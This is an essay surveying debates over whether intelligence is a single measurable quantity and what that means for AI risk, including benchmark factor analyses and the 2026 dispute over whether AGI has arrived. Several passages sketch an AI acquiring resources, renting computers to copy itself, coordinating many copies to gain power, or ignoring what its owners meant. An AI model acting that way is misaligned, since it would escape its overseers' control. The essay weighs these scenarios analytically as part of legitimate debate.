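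Another commenter asked how anyone could tell an intelligent general from a lucky one. If a general wins four even battles in a row, one equally competent general in sixteen would do the same by chance. Alexander answered that if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, the general is about 93 percent likely to be skilled. This depends heavily on the starting assumption. If only one general in twenty has a skill that always brings victory, and the rest win half their battles, the chance that this one is skilled is

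0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/16) = 0.46

The commenter also wondered whether a general's skill would carry over to anything besides battles. Alexander pointed out that a dog would be a bad general, chess player and chef, and that teaching it military theory would not help. Humans did not evolve separate abilities for chess and submarine warfare, so he attributed their advantage in both to general intelligence. He saw no reason why intelligence beyond the human level would not bring further advantages.

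In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel conceded that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but argued that it is too vague to use for estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage or how large that advantage would be. He compared it to "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts, which the writers typed wherever the crew had to get out of trouble, and which consultants later replaced with jargon.

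The comparison with *Star Trek* is unfair because "intelligent" rules some things out, which "tech" did not. But Kruel is right about the size of the advantage. Because speed has units, we can calculate that a cheetah running at 90 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in 4 seconds, while a sprinter running at 36 kilometres an hour takes 10. We can at best infer from "more intelligent" who is likely to win, not by how much.

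Estimates of size have to come from something more specific, and MIRI offers an example. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will have seen 100,000. MIRI estimates that Britain's National Health Service has that many contacts with patients in 3.6 hours, so a program that learned from one year of its records would have about 50,000 years of medical experience. Both sides can argue about this figure without defining intelligence. A critic can point out that the records leave out much of what a doctor notices, and that a program with 2,500 times as much experience as the doctor would not be 2,500 times better at medicine.

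### From ability to power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) adds that by this definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence could instead be defined as skill with abstract concepts, but Patel observes that physicists, who have that skill, do not run the world. He thinks power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to work together.

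Cegłowski needed to show where an argument like Bostrom's changes the meaning of a word, and Patel has found a likely place. Suppose someone argues that AI is becoming more intelligent because it writes better programs, that more intelligent beings get what they want, and that AI will therefore get what it wants. "Intelligent" means skilled at technical work in the first step and successful in general in the second.

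Dividing by resources handles the case of Stalin, because his police and army count as resources. But it also means that a high intelligence score no longer implies power. A person who does a great deal with very little can score higher than a clumsy dictator and still lose to him. So a defender needs the further premise that the machine will be able to obtain resources.

Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. MIRI replied that an AI could hire someone to do it. With an internet connection, a program can trade shares, send email, hire freelancers and rent more computers to run copies of itself. These are claims about banks, employers and computer companies, and a fraud expert could say which of them is hardest for a program to get past.

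Patel expects automated firms to outcompete other firms in the normal way, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone else. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him. A reader replied that AI models could resemble Britain more than Trevithick. Thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, whereas among humans these skills belong to different people who want different things. Patel's argument is a strong reason to doubt that one very clever machine would automatically become powerful, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large number of them could if they worked together and people let them run things.

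### Would an intelligent machine know what we meant?

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast whether the pursuit of true AI is a major existential risk, with Russell arguing that it is. Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, she said, so calling it superhumanly intelligent would be a mistake. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down an objective that covers everything people care about.

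One listener concluded that Russell and Mitchell were using the word "intelligent" in different senses. Russell seemed to mean a system that can flexibly influence the future for many different goals (intelligence₁, in Chalmers's numbering), and Mitchell seemed to mean one that is also helpful and friendly (intelligence₂). Russell could therefore agree that a machine that burns up the universe lacks intelligence₂, and Mitchell could agree that it has a frightening amount of intelligence₁. The machine would be equally dangerous whether or not they called it intelligent.

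This reading may be unfair to Mitchell. She could also have meant that a machine without common sense would make too many blunders to obtain the energy. She could make that claim without the word "intelligent", and it could be true, because a machine that cannot work out what its owner meant by a short instruction will probably misread its suppliers and opponents too.

Even if Mitchell is right about that, a machine could understand what people meant and not act on it. Grown children often know what their parents wanted them to want, and want something else. So without using the word "intelligence", Russell and Mitchell can still disagree about whether the training that makes a machine good at understanding people also makes it do what they intended, and researchers can study that question in actual systems.

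### Does the argument need a single scale?

Some critics accuse people who fear an intelligence explosion of treating intelligence as a Platonic form, a perfect thing that exists apart from any particular mind. Scott Alexander replied in 2023 that the argument only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that strength does. Arm strength and leg strength are different, but they tend to go together, and everyone understands the claim that a gorilla is stronger than a child. He pointed out that math and verbal scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72. He also thought recent AI supported his view, because developers had made progress by training large general networks on more data, without building a separate part for each skill.

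One critic replied by inventing a "football quotient", the total of a player's scores for skills such as dribbling and shooting. It would be a fairly good guide to who plays well, even though two players with the same total might have quite different skills. If the test had a written part on the rules and a practical part on the pitch, American adults' scores on the two would probably correlate, because people who play the game learn the rules. The critic guessed that GPT-4 would score in the top 1 percent on the written part and zero on the practical part, and that a trained monkey would do the reverse. On this view, human abilities correlate partly because nearly all people have eyes, memory, language and control of their limbs. AI systems need not have all of these, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

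The critic is right that a correlation found in people may not hold among machines, as the tape recorder with its million digits also shows. But another reader pointed out that the argument for an intelligence explosion still works if we treat intelligence as a bundle of abilities. A machine could be dangerous without being better than people at everything. It would need only enough of the right abilities, and a single scale doesn't help us work out which those are.

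Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the fullest case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. They argue that if one plausible formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another formula about as plausible will give a very different score. Humans also look less general than people suppose once we consider environments such as the deep sea, or tasks such as communicating with dolphins by echolocation.

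Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a strange failure does not disprove a system's general intelligence. Invisible changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it, and critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. If they are right, the trivial failures that Toby Walsh predicted for GPT-6 Astra would not refute the claim that it is generally intelligent. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not prove that a system has general intelligence.

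Some popular claims do need a scale of intelligence. A graph that shows AI rising past the village idiot and then Einstein needs a measurable quantity on its vertical axis. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence cannot grow exponentially if amounts of it cannot be put in order. Calling an AI "a thousand times smarter than us" also requires a scale. Bostrom defined superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. That definition needs no scale, but an AI could be dangerous without meeting it.

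Giving up the scale does not make AI safer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect machines to become just like us before they surpass us may be caught off guard. A system could write software far better than any human and still make mistakes that no child would make.

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace much of the disagreement about AI risk to different views of what intelligence is. The people they call realists think intelligence is one universal capacity, and worry most about superintelligence. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to its own setting, and worry more about harms in particular areas, such as biased decisions in criminal justice. Researchers may well divide this way, but neither worry follows from the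 corresponding view of intelligence. A pluralist who believed that machines would soon outdo people at AI research, hacking and persuasion would have as much reason for alarm as any realist. Oldenburg and colleagues also argue that if pluralists count every strategy that suits its surroundings as intelligent, nearly every living species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest it would then be more useful to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents.

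### Is there a general factor across AI models?

Whether abilities correlate in machines is a question of fact, and researchers have tried to answer it by analyzing AI models' benchmark scores the way Spearman analyzed schoolchildren's exam scores.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in typical human samples. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, because the benchmarks were fairly similar and true general intelligence should also appear in spatial tests. They preferred the term "general achievement", meaning mostly acquired knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor accounting for 75 percent of the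 variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and presents this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, a single component accounted for 90 percent of the variance in scores.

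A figure that high is suspect because Gould's objection about his turtle and the price of Swiss cheese applies here. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. Krakauer therefore removed the trend over time and checked whether a model that was unusually good for its date on one benchmark was also unusually good on the others. It usually was, and the component still accounted for 77 percent.

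He also divided the models by period and used four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variance from the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened as companies began building models that specialise in long chains of reasoning. The figures are consistent with that, but he warns that four models are too few to confirm it. The best models were also scoring close to full marks on some benchmarks by then, which left little variation to correlate. When he added models one at a time instead of dividing them by period, the first component stayed above 90 percent.

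His other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the general component and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic would produce an average close to this whether or not abilities trade off against each other. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. If one is above zero, the others must be below zero on balance, and with five benchmarks the average correlation has to be about −1/4. But the arithmetic doesn't fix the individual correlations. Competition mathematics still went with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), while arithmetic and science were strongly opposed (−0.80). This pattern suggests at least two narrower groups of abilities beneath the general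 one.

These results partly support Alexander. Language models that do better on one kind of written test tend to do better on others, and the correlation is probably stronger than in people. The reason may simply be that companies that spend more on computing and data get models that are better at most things, and that they also train with the popular benchmarks in mind. For a forecast, it may be enough to know that the same spending improves many abilities at once.

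But all these models are of much the same type, so the results don't answer the critic's question about GPT-3 and a self-driving car. Krakauer's benchmarks also didn't test whether a model can win people's trust, raise money or run an organisation. The results give some reason to expect that a model that is better at mathematics will be better at programming, but almost none to expect that it will be better at these other tasks.

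### Has AI already reached the human level?

In February 2026 *Nature* published an article by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concluded that "by reasonable standards" there are already "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They started from a common informal definition of such a system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They asked for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each.

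In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) replies that they never said what intelligence is, and he finds three faults in the definition. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. It is too broad because it also covers good imitations of intelligence, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would include fool's gold. And it lists things that follow from intelligence instead of giving its essence, like defining water as a clear liquid. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

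Chen and his colleagues can easily answer the charge of circularity by dropping "cognitive" and listing the tasks. The comparison with gold is a better objection. A miner does need more than colour to prove that his yellow metal is gold. But people could tell gold from pyrite long before chemists knew what gold was, because gold is nearly four times as dense and flattens under a hammer, while pyrite shatters. Feser offers no such test for machines. One of his readers asked him to name something that requires intelligence and that a computer will therefore never be able to do.

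He thinks no test is necessary. A conjuror's methods can produce only the appearance of magic, however good the show, and he holds that computers are in the same position because they process symbols by their physical form and not by their meaning. His main objection is that machines of this type cannot grasp meaning, and a better definition from Chen and his colleagues would not change his mind.

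Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that the known process by which a language model generates text is enough to explain what it does, without supposing any understanding or intelligence. To establish general intelligence, he argues, one would need evidence of behaviour that the process cannot fully account for. This standard is too demanding, because a person would not lack intelligence even if neuroscientists could explain everything that person did by the firing of brain cells.

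*Turing cycles* (2026), another philosopher's reply, criticizes the question more than the answer. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so AI may have reached it in one sense but not another. On that view, Chen and his colleagues would do better to report which abilities machines have.

Feser could accept such a report without giving up anything he believes. He and the four authors would still disagree about whether the machine understands what it is doing, which may be one of the disputes that nobody can restate in simpler words. But no step in the argument about danger requires the machine to understand anything in Feser's sense. A program that only imitates an expert at breaking into banks' computers can still steal money if it imitates the expert well enough.
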